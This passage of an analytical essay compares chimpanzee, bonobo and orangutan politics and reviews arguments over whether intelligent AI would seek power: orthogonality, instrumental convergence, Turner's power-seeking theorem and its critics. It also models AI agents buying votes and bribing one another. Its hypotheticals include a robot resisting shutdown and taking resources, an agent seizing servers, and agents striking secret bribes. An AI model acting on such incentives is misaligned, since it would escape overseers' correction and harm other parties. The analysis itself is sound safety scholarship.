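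Thirty pairs mated at least once, and in 21 of them the male had given the female meat during the 22 months. Those males mated with the female about twice as often as males who had never given her any. The difference remained after Gomes and Boesch allowed for the male's rank, the female's age, how much time the pair spent together and how often she begged from him. It also remained when they excluded meat given to females who were fertile at the time, but it disappeared when they counted only that meat. So males did not seem to be swapping meat for sex immediately, though there were fewer such gifts and the analysis could have missed a weak effect.

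The comparison rests on only nine pairs in which the male gave nothing. A bigger problem for the idea that males exchange meat for mating is that females who received more meat from a male, or received it more often, did not mate with him more than females who received a little. Perhaps a single gift is enough to establish good relations, or perhaps females who get on well with a male are more likely both to mate with him and to eat beside him, for reasons the study did not measure.

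Even if the exchange is real, it differs somewhat from a politician's use of favours, because the female does not back the male against anyone. Gomes and Boesch mention that males in other communities exchange meat for support in fights, which would be a side payment in the full sense.

The rival explanation is that owners share because beggars make refusing unpleasant. Some beggars sit and stare, while others grab at the carcass or put a hand over the owner's mouth. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* (John, Duguid and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier work suggesting that begging is the main influence on who gets meat at Gombe, also in Tanzania. Harassment slows the owner's eating, so he benefits immediately from giving some meat away. If owners share only for this reason, sharing is closer to giving in to extortion than to offering a bribe.

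John and colleagues tested sharing at a sanctuary in Uganda, with 13 chimpanzees in eight groups of three. They put half a watermelon or half a papaya on a platform outside the enclosure. In some trials one chimpanzee could pull the platform in alone. In others two had to pull the ends of a rope at the same time while the third did nothing. Whoever got hold of the fruit spent about 83% of the trial eating, with or without a helper. Helpers got no more than bystanders did. Their shares depended on how close they had been to the fruit when it arrived.

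Helpers did beg more than bystanders, as if they expected a share. Begging tended to bring more food, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance. A chimpanzee that kept track of favours should have found it easy to reward a helper standing nearby, so the experiment is evidence against chimpanzees exchanging food for help, at least within a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about partners who have known each other for years in the wild. Two studies at Taï found that chimpanzees who took part in a hunt got more meat than those who only watched, but neither ruled out that the hunters were simply nearer the meat.

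Harassment cannot explain all sharing either. Females at Taï rarely harassed males in the disruptive ways seen elsewhere. At Bossou in Guinea, Hockings and colleagues recorded 58 cases of chimpanzees sharing crops taken from farms, mostly papaya, and saw no aggression in any of them. Adult males gave mainly to females of reproductive age. One female received most of these gifts, and the second-ranking male gave to her more often than the alpha did. He was also her companion on half of the occasions when she went off alone with a male, compared with 36% for the alpha. This evidence is suggestive at best, because so much of it depends on one female. Males shared crops with each other only once, so there is no sign that males at Bossou shared food to gain male allies.

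Chimpanzees probably give food partly because it benefits them later. There is much weaker evidence that they use food to gain support when competing for rank, and Nikkie's tolerance of Yeroen is a better example of a political favour than any gift of meat.

### From cliques to killing

Yeroen changed partners too often for his alliances to count as factions. Something closer to a faction formed at Gombe in the early 1970s, when a chimpanzee community that Jane Goodall was studying split in two. Between 1974 and 1978, males from the northern group raided the southern group and killed half a dozen of their former companions.

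Feldblum, Manfredi and colleagues (2018), in *The timing and causes of a unique chimpanzee community fission*, reconstructed the split from old field records of who groomed whom, who kept company with whom and where each chimpanzee ranged. The subgroups drew apart sharply in 1971 and 1972, when there were unusually many males for each fertile female and three high-ranking males were fighting for dominance. These were Humphrey, the new alpha, and Charlie and Hugh, who spent their time in the south. Humphrey could intimidate either of them alone but avoided them when they were together, according to Duke University's *How Infighting Turns Toxic for Chimpanzees* (2018). The quarrel among these three ended up dividing the whole community, with most males staying with those they had already preferred.

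Goodall had lured the chimpanzees with bananas, and some researchers suspected that the food had brought together two communities that were already separate. Feldblum and colleagues found a single community with the beginnings of subgroups. But they inferred friendships partly from which males arrived together at the feeding station, so they could not fully determine what the chimpanzees would have done without bananas.

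A second chimpanzee community has now split, at Ngogo in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where nobody fed the chimpanzees. The community was the largest ever recorded, with nearly 200 members. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the split using 30 years of observations. For two decades, individuals often switched between two loose clusters, Western and Central. Then, on 24 June 2015, a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* quotes Sandel, who was there, as saying that observers had never seen anything like it.

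By 2017 the clusters used largely separate parts of the forest, and the middle of the old territory had become a border. By 2018 they were two groups, the Western with 83 chimpanzees and the Central with 107. Over the next seven years the Western group made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. Researchers saw some of these attacks and established others from physical evidence, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). The toll may be higher, because another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without having seemed ill. The attacks have continued since the study's data ended in 2024.

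Some victims had been close companions of chimpanzees in the group that later attacked them. A photograph in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) shows two friends, Morton and Garrison, sitting together in 2013. Garrison ended up in the Western group, whose members killed Morton in 2024.

The killers came from the Western group, which was the smaller of the two. In 2018 it had 10 males over the age of 12, while the Central group had 30, according to Sciency Thoughts' summary of the research, *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026). The Western males had closer bonds with one another, which seems to have mattered more than numbers.

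The clusters came close to being factions from 2015 to 2017, when each was becoming a lasting subgroup inside one community. By the time of the killings they were separate groups with no joint decision left to influence, much like two ant supercolonies at a border. The primatologist Michael Wilson makes a similar point in Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026), calling the conflict "a group fission followed by fighting" instead of a civil war.

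Nobody knows why the Ngogo community split. It may have grown too large for every male to stay on good terms with the rest. Several adult males who may have linked the two clusters died in 2014, and a new alpha took over the following year. Sandel and colleagues emphasise the breakdown of relationships. Wilson asks what caused that breakdown and suggests competition over land or food, but Sandel suspects that food was not short.

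None of these explanations relies mainly on intelligence. Many primate groups split, and *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons* attributes many of the splits to females competing for food. Lemurs live in very small groups, and females sometimes drive out subordinates, who may then start their own groups. Natural selection might also favour killing neighbours. Before the split, the Ngogo chimpanzees had killed many members of neighbouring groups and taken over territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that their females then bore more young and more of the infants survived. Lions, wolves and banded mongooses also fight other groups of their own species, sometimes to the death.

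Intelligence may still have affected who ended up on which side. Argentine ants attack whatever smells foreign, but the Ngogo males came to treat old companions as outsiders after years of living and patrolling together, though nothing about their bodies changed in 2015. To do this, an animal must be able to revise its sense of who belongs to its group. The same ability could presumably let former enemies make peace, although that has not happened at Ngogo so far.

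### Bonobos and orangutans

Intelligence alone does not seem to produce politics of this kind, because bonobos behave differently. They are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and also live in stable, distinct groups. In Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, a researcher named Brooks points out that bonobos can be aggressive, but that their groups form tolerant and cooperative associations when they meet, without the lethal conflicts of chimpanzees.

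Bonobos also have politics. Females often ally against males and can outrank them, and a male's standing depends partly on his mother's support. Male bonobos seldom form the sort of alliance that made the chimpanzee Nikkie alpha. The two species have similar minds but differ in who allies with whom and in how far they escalate conflicts.

Orangutans are a more extreme case. They use tools, solve puzzles and do about as well as chimpanzees on many tests of reasoning, but adults spend most of their time alone or with dependent young. The usual explanation is that the fruit in their forests is too scattered to feed a large group. Full-grown males warn one another off with long-distance calls and sometimes fight savagely over a fertile female, each for himself. They have plenty of conflict and even a kind of dominance, but no lasting group whose decisions they could influence and little that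 an ally could help them win. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has cited orangutans to argue that intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate, but the males' fights suggest that orangutans are still rivals, even though they have little political life.

Three species are too few to isolate a cause, and these three differ in diet and habitat as well as in social life. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that any mind about as capable as an ape's will develop chimpanzee politics. Group life and the value of allies explain the differences in the species' politics better than intelligence does.

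### Which way does causation run?

The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis, which holds that political life drove the evolution of intelligence, owes much to *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). In that paper, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes are so much cleverer than finding food seemed to require, and answered that the hard problems come from other apes. A fruit stays where it is while an animal works out how to reach it, but a rival responds to each move, so an animal gains by thinking further ahead than its companions.

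Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), partly from cases of apparent deception. In one, a young baboon watched an adult dig up a root, then screamed as if under attack. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. In 1992, Robin Dunbar found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He took this to mean that keeping track of many relationships requires more brain.

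Group size is a crude measure of social life, however. Muriquis live in large groups without a hierarchy, while orangutans have large brains but are mostly solitary. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size and common ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size, but group size and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had brains about a quarter larger than those of leaf-eaters of the same weight. Fruit provides more energy for a large brain, and finding it requires remembering which trees will be ripe and when.

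Defenders of the social hypothesis reply that it concerns the neocortex, not the whole brain. The cause also need not be single, since a richer diet might have supplied the energy for large brains that social life then made useful. Still, the result leaves the social explanation much less secure than its popularity suggests.

If the hypothesis is right, natural selection favoured intelligence because cleverer animals left more offspring in groups where animals competed through alliances. The competition had to come first, among animals less clever than their descendants. The primatologist Alison Jolly had noticed something like this in lemurs in the 1960s. They were much worse than monkeys at handling objects, yet had a comparably rich social life. The hypothesis therefore does not imply that greater intelligence makes animals compete more through alliances.

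This is also why finding intelligence and politics together is weak evidence that intelligence leads to politics. If competition within groups favoured large brains, large brains would have evolved mostly in lineages that already had such competition, even if intelligence had no effect on politics.

Intelligence probably does have some influence on political behaviour. A less intelligent male than Yeroen probably could not have played Luit and Nikkie off against each other, and once rivals can do that, everyone else needs to be cleverer to keep up. Greater intelligence can therefore make an existing struggle more elaborate, and perhaps more dangerous, by improving the means of competing. It would make little political difference to an orangutan with nobody to recruit and no group to lead.

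Octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from apes. Their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most species live alone for a year or two and never know their parents. Yet they learn to open jars, navigate mazes and escape from tanks. Social competition probably doesn't explain this intelligence. A better explanation is that they had to hunt varied prey and avoid predators without a shell for protection. Octopuses fight over dens and sometimes eat each other, but they are not known to form alliances. They show that an animal can be considerably intelligent without being political, but we don't know how such an intelligent animal would behave if it had to live in a group and depend on the others for what it wanted.

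## Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

Several well-known scientists argue that intelligence has no connection with a wish for power, so a machine would want to dominate only if somebody built it to. Their critics accept much of this but reply that a machine without that wish could still seek power, because power would help it achieve almost any other goal.

### Why clever machines might not want to dominate

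In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that stories about machines seizing control project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else. This definition leaves out wisdom about what is worth wanting, which a broader one could include. It suits the question because people worry about machines that are good at planning, and a machine might plan well without being wise.

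The next premise is that the human desire for rank came from natural selection. In a longer version of the argument, *We're told to fear robots* in Popular Science, Pinker adds that natural selection is inherently competitive, so human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources. The evidence from insects and apes fits this, since animals were competing to reproduce long before any of them could plan.

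In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue mainly from the fact that machines did not evolve. Animals have a survival instinct because it helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal to dominate others but do not make it want to. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* likens AI development to the domestication of animals, because developers choose which systems get to "reproduce" and favour the friendly and obedient ones.

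This premise is the weakest. Natural selection is only one way to acquire an inclination. AI models have no ancestors that fought over mates, but language models learn from text written by people, whose ancestors did. Pinker's example of a harmless intelligence is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses its ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. The example shows that an intelligent being without any wish for power is conceivable, but not that developers would get one by default.

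Zador and LeCun also cite animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Male and female elephants presumably do not differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain why they behave so differently. This makes the example better evidence than most comparisons between species. Zador and LeCun's other example, the mostly solitary orangutan, is weaker evidence.

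One view is that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and Pinker finds it telling that many forecasters never imagine AI developing "along female lines". But female bonobos form alliances and can outrank males, and honeybee workers, which are all female, destroy one another's eggs. Even in elephants, testosterone explains only how a male's body produces the behaviour, which evolved because males that won fights fathered more calves. The elephants did not have to work out that dominance was useful. A machine has no testosterone, but it might be able to work that out for itself.

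LeCun later made a different claim, in posts that Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. He wrote that evolution gave people "hardwired drives for dominance or submission", and that AI assistants will simply have drives to submit. He added that political and business leaders often have advisers cleverer than themselves, so people need not feel threatened when they lead clever machines. Most of the critics quoted in the article objected to the claim about people, because others had used similar ideas to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun replied that he did not believe in any natural hierarchy.

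A separate problem with the claim about machines is that it now depends on developers reliably giving them a wish to submit. The 2019 argument was that machines would have no wish to dominate, so developers would not need to remove one. The comparison with advisers also assumes that the leader can dismiss them, but whether a machine would let people switch it off is part of what the two sides disagree about.

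The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas rejects the idea that a new kind of mind must replace people. In Bratton and Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, a published conversation, he calls this "dominance-hierarchy thinking". Monkeys fight each other for mates, he says, but it makes no sense to extend that logic to different species. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and later found new places to live in the guts of animals. He allows that there have also been die-offs. One species can ruin another without any contest for rank, by needing the same land. His argument is also about people and machines, whereas two AI agents that need the same computing time are more like monkeys competing for mates.

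### Power as a means to other ends

People who worry about power-seeking machines share some of Pinker's views. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), also warns against attributing human motives to machines. He suggests that an artificial mind might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. There are minor exceptions, since a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

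Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly good and then want it. Because intelligence and final goals are independent, we cannot infer from a machine's intelligence either that it will want to rule or that it will be kind.

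The disagreement is about whether an AI would seek power as a means to its other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, is a robot that wants only to play chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More energy and computing power would help it, so it has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone. It also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed, because it would play less chess if it had a different one.

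Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, reasoning better, and acquiring technology and resources. Critics have disputed individual items. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, for example, argues that rational agents won't necessarily tend to preserve their goals.

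Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", though the later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes them as instrumental subgoals. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Most people have good reason to file a tax return and would stop if they no longer had to, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

Pinker asks why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. Bostrom argues that it could want to without any alpha-male psychology, because the safeguards might prevent it from reaching its goal. Pinker replies that engineers build and test machines gradually, with plenty of time to add precautions. He also argues that balancing conflicting goals and understanding what people mean are part of intelligence, so a clever machine would not flood a town just because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. This second reply is hard to reconcile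 with Pinker's own starting point, because a clever machine may well understand that nobody wants the town flooded and still not share that preference.

In Bostrom's argument, a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that power would be useful and to find a way of getting it, though intelligence does not supply its goals. An ordinary chess program does not resist being switched off, because it has no information about the switch. Greater intelligence could therefore make power-seeking more common even if machines' final goals stayed the same.

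### A theorem about keeping options open

Pinker, LeCun and Zador, among others, have raised the possibility that people worry about AI seeking power only because they project human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses this possibility by proving a theorem that assumes nothing about instincts.

For example, an agent has to choose between two doors and cannot come back. The first door leads only to outcome A, but behind the second the agent can choose between outcomes B and C. Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goal, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best for it. The second door is then better in two cases out of three, because it is the right choice if the best outcome is either B or C. With nine outcomes behind the second door, it would be better in nine cases out of ten, and with n outcomes, the proportion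 is n/(n + 1).

Now suppose A is being shut down. An agent that is off stays off, while one that is still running can reach many outcomes. Most possible goals would therefore favour staying on, even if they have nothing to do with survival.

Turner and colleagues take any set of scores that an agent might give the outcomes and consider every way of rearranging them, so they do not need to assume that each outcome is equally likely to be the best. If the scores are 5, 2 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C, and A gets the 5 in only two. Whenever A scores higher than both B and C, swapping the scores of A and B produces a goal that favours the second door, so the rearrangements that favour the first door can never outnumber those that favour the second. The claim that "most" goals favour keeping options open is based on counting rearrangements like these, and the count does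 not show which goals a real machine is likely to have.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Power is measured, roughly, as the average score across possible goals that an agent could get from its current position by always choosing the best option for its goal. If each outcome's score is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with one outcome left averages 0.5, while an agent that can choose the best of four averages 0.8.

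In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, but moving away leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Turner and colleagues show that most ways of scoring those outcomes make it best to stay alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system. Seeking power in this sense can be harmless, since the same reasoning suggests that a robot crossing a room will usually avoid breaking a vase because that would reduce its options.

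Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The theorem covers only agents that choose perfectly, in environments with a finite number of states. It also does not establish when seeking power would take power from others.

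### Objections to counting goals

Nobody picks an AI's goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with the example of someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime. That does not make a decent person likely to commit one, because people do not get their values at random.

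Thorstad also shows that the result of the count is easy to change. Suppose the agent could enter "Dreamland" instead of shutting down. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could easily make an unwanted AI harmless by giving it this option. A sensible agent would probably treat all these states as much the same outcome, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

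In the example with two doors, this would be like turning A into nine outcomes by offering nine kinds of wallpaper. The outcomes available to a machine that keeps running plausibly differ in ways that matter more than wallpaper, but that is an assumption about machines' goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

Turner has since argued something similar. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* accepts that the world determines which plans are possible and how much an AI would have to sacrifice to choose a safe one. But which plan an AI chooses also depends on how it makes decisions. A reader defended counting with an analogy from physics. Someone who closes an opening between two containers of gas will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked the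 particles could do it, but without one the count is a good guide. Training is an attempt to build something like that device for goals, so how useful the count is depends on how well training works.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the argument without counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent too soon will leave the goal less fully achieved, whatever it is. This is hard to deny, but the paper concedes that it shows only "an incentive, not a prediction", because it doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

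An agent may have other goals that outweigh the incentive to seek power. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people want some money and influence, but very few want to rule the world. Predicting a takeover therefore requires much more than showing that power is useful.

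Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. The model refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what it would do, since it gave up nothing by refusing in a conversation.

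Modest goals give an agent less reason to seek power. Suppose an agent has one report to write and a 99% chance of finishing it. Taking over another team's servers would raise this to 99.9% if nobody stopped it, but there is a 5% chance that someone would notice and stop it before it finished anything. Its overall chance would fall to about 95%, so it should leave the servers alone. Now suppose the agent wants to write as many reports as possible, and the servers would double its output. Even with the same risk, it could expect to write 1.9 times as many reports by taking them.

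Bostrom warns that a limited goal does not guarantee limited behaviour. An agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. But each further check would be worth less, and the agent would continue only while it gave up nothing by doing so. Some goals are even best achieved by giving up power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take control.

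Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the argument. If one position offers every option that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer it, because the extra options cannot make the agent's best option worse. The argument is harder to apply to most real choices, which open some possibilities and close others.

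Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of one half, and the other three then have a probability of one sixth each. An agent that dislikes just one outcome will prefer the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes just one outcome will prefer the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is one half instead of one third. So we cannot predict which position an agent will choose, or even rank the two by how much power they offer, without knowing something about its goals.

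Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because that much power would let it achieve almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world with many powerful agents, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things.

### Seeking power without politics

None of this shows that machines would form factions or buy votes. An agent can gain power in Turner's sense by learning a language or backing up its files, without involving anyone else. Even an agent that gains power at others' expense may not be acting politically. Omohundro expects the chess robot to break into other machines and steal resources, which would not be political because there is no joint decision to influence.

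The software agent that offered a favour for a vote would have had no reason to bargain if it could have divided the computing time on its own. Greater ability could therefore make an agent less political, much as Luit, the strongest of the three male chimpanzees at Arnhem, needed allies less than his rivals did.

One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. They would become rivals only if they wanted different toppings and would no longer give way.

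Bostrom's argument for gathering unlimited resources mostly concerns an agent without serious rivals. He acknowledges that rivals of similar power would complicate it in ways that nobody fully understands. The argument that power is useful is therefore strongest for an agent that could control almost everything, and such an agent would have little need for allies. Politics is more likely among agents of similar strength that depend on one another, but the argument predicts much less about them. Whether they would bargain or form factions depends on how far their goals conflict and what they could gain from one another's support.

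## When bribes and factions pay, and what copying and binding agreements change

Agents of similar strength that need one another's support may have reason to bargain. In a small example, three AI agents, A, B and C, vote on a plan that needs a majority. The plan would give A 100 more hours of computing time but take 20 hours from B and 50 from C. Each agent wants only to get as much computing time as possible for its own task, so B and C vote no and the plan fails, although the three together would have gained 30 hours.

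### Buying one vote

A can change the result by giving B more than 20 hours in exchange for its vote. If A gives 25, the plan passes, B gains 5 hours overall and A keeps 75. C loses 50 hours and has no part in the bargain.

Now suppose C would lose 90 hours under the plan instead of 50. The deal is just as good for A and B, so it still goes through, but the group as a whole loses 10 hours.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Group |
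|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A pays B 25, C's loss is 50 | 75 | 5 | −50 | 30 |
| A pays B 25, C's loss is 90 | 75 | 5 | −90 | −10 |

Some economists and political scientists have seen deals like the first one as a reason to let people trade votes. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) explains that majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, so an almost indifferent majority always beats an intense minority. If votes were for sale, those who cared most could buy more influence and compensate the sellers. The second deal is a problem because A compensates only the seller.

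C could try to outbid A. B loses 20 hours if the plan passes, so it will sell its vote to A only if A offers at least 20 more than C does. If C stands to lose 50, it will bid up to 50, and A can win by offering a little over 70. If C stands to lose 90, A would have to offer more than 110, which is more than the plan is worth to it. Open bidding for B's vote therefore gives the better result for the group in both cases, but only if C knows about the deal, has something to offer, and can reply before the vote. If A makes its offer in a private message, C may meet none of these conditions.

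### Why a vote can cost almost nothing

B can insist on 20 hours only if the plan would fail without its vote. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2019) analyses a leader who approaches opponents one at a time and makes each a single offer. Suppose A approaches B first. If B refuses, A can turn to C, who would demand 50 hours, and A would agree because the plan is worth 100. B can foresee that the plan will pass anyway, so refusing would only delay its 20-hour loss by one round. If an hour in the next round is worth 99% of an hour now, that delay is worth 12 minutes of computing time to B, and B will sell its vote for that amount.

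The agent most strongly opposed to a plan may be the one that sells its vote. Suppose C would lose 110 hours under the plan, more than A can offer in compensation. B would then know that A needed its vote and would hold out for 20 hours. A should therefore approach C first. C knows that if it refuses, A can still buy B's vote for 20 hours, so C accepts about an hour for its vote, even though the plan will take 110 hours from it. Chen and Zápal offer this as one explanation of the "Tullock paradox", the observation that people seeking political favours often pay far less than the favours are worth.

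The trick depends on A making all the offers and on B and C not acting together. If B and C agreed to sell their votes together or not at all, A would have to cover their combined loss. A unanimity rule has a similar effect, because A then needs every vote. A could cover the 70 hours this requires in the original example, but not the 110 required when C's loss is 90. In Chen and Zápal's model, a plan passes under unanimity only when the total gain exceeds the total loss, while majority rule can pass plans that do more harm than good.

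The timing of payment also matters. Suppose A would gain 100 hours from a plan and needs two votes from three opponents, who would lose 40, 70 and 80 hours. If A promises to pay only once the plan goes to a vote, the plan fails, because the two smallest losses add up to 110. But A could give the first opponent 40 hours immediately. A can't recover those hours, so it still stands to gain 100 from finding one more vote. That is more than either remaining opponent would lose, so neither can hold out, and one sells its vote for almost nothing. A spends about 40 hours in total to pass a plan that makes the others lose 190.

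*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee at no cost by offering a different reward for a decisive vote. In the example, A could promise B and C a few minutes each for voting yes, or their full loss plus an hour if that vote is decisive. If B expects C to vote yes, the plan will pass anyway, so B may as well take the few minutes. If B expects C to vote no, B's vote is decisive and the larger reward more than covers its loss. Voting yes is better for B in both cases, and the same is true for C. Both vote yes, so neither vote is decisive and A never owes the larger reward.

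For an offer like this to work, A must be able to see how each agent voted, so a secret ballot would prevent it. The others must also believe that A would pay the large sum if it had to. Software agents could probably meet both requirements more easily than people can, since a program could read the count and release the payment automatically.

### When a bribe pays

A's payment becomes a bribe if the firm has told all three agents to vote for whatever helps the firm most. Without any payments, agents who follow this instruction and judge the plan correctly will pass it when the group would gain 30 hours and reject it when the group would lose 10. A would then need a bribe only to pass a harmful plan.

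Whether the bribe is worthwhile depends partly on the risk of discovery. Suppose B would betray its duty for a large enough bribe, and the firm takes 500 hours from each party to any bribe it discovers. If the chance of discovery is 5%, each loses 25 hours on average. B will then want at least 45 hours, which leaves A with 30 after allowing for its own risk. At 10% the expected penalty is 50 hours each, B wants at least 70, and A would end up 20 hours worse off. The bribe stops being worthwhile at 8%. Rare checks can therefore deter bribery if the penalty is large, but only among agents that care about what the firm can take from them, and an agent about to finish its only task may not need the hours.

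### Dividing 90 hours

The plan at least created something to share. If the same three agents instead divide a fixed 90 hours by majority vote, A and B might agree to take 45 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 50 hours and keep 40, which is better for both of them. B, who now has nothing, can offer C 45 and keep 45. A can respond in the same way, and the offers can continue indefinitely.

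An equal division is no more stable. If each agent has 30 hours, any two can vote to take 45 each. Every division has this problem. The totals for the three possible pairs add up to 180 hours, because each agent belongs to two pairs. The average for a pair is 60, so at least one pair has 60 or less and could vote itself the full 90.

In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members, and here it is empty. In simple voting games, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto, according to *The Core* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham. If A had a veto, the only stable result would be for A to get all 90 hours. If B got even 10 hours, A could offer C 5 for its vote and keep the other 85.

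In practice, people often reach an agreement. *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014) describes an experiment in which three players had to divide a payoff, and pairs did best by leaving the third out. Agreements among all three were still the most likely result, even when the core was empty. Endless cycles also seem rare in real politics. Ballingrud and Dougherty found unstable coalitions and majority cycles at the US Constitutional Convention, in the votes on how to distribute seats in the national legislature, but they had picked a case where both were likely. Ideas of fairness and rules about who may propose what probably keep most groups from cycling. A group of machines might lack ideas of fairness, or might have learned them from people.

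An empty core also gives agents a reason to form factions. Suppose A and B agree to take 45 hours each at every vote from now on. C can offer A as much as 89 hours to change sides once. If A accepts, the alliance ends, and A can expect an average of 30 hours at each later vote. A gains 44 hours now but loses 15 at each later vote, so it comes out ahead only if it expects fewer than three more votes. Loyalty therefore makes sense for agents that meet repeatedly and remember who betrayed whom. The three male chimpanzees at Arnhem met repeatedly and remembered betrayals, but the value of an ally kept changing and none of their alliances lasted.

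These bargains require that the agents have conflicting goals, need one another's consent, have something to trade, and can ensure that deals are kept. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### Agents that want the same thing

Suppose all three agents want the firm's software to work, and an hour of computing time is equally useful for this whichever agent has it. They will all vote for the plan if the group gains 30 hours and against it if the group loses 10, so A has no reason to bribe the others.

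They may still disagree about facts, such as whether the plan will waste time. The obvious remedy is to share evidence, but if the disagreement persists, trading votes can make sense again. Suppose A expects its own plan to gain the firm 30 hours and B's plan to lose 5, while B expects its own plan to gain 40 hours and A's to lose 10. If each votes for the other's plan, A expects the firm to gain 25 hours in total and B expects 30. Copies of one model should disagree like this less often if they share their evidence, because they learned from the same data.

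If A, B and C are copies with self-regarding goals, every number in the example stays the same. Their likeness might make it easier to agree in advance, however. Before they know which of them will be A, each can expect to gain 10 hours from the original plan and to lose about 3 from the version in which C loses 90. All three would therefore favour a rule of adopting only plans that benefit the group. But once A knows its role, it would do better by buying B's vote, so they also need a way to hold each other to the rule.

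Some AI safety researchers expect cooperation between similar systems to be easy. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will probably use copies of a few models or imitate methods that have already worked. Systems that think alike should predict one another more easily and may agree on what a fair split is. Critics reply that people are built much alike and still go to war, and that even identical systems can be rivals. Defenders answer that copies will be far more alike than people and could probably cooperate even when each has a goal about itself. Much depends on how the copies are trained or instructed afterwards. If one negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, their developers may make them pursue opposite goals.

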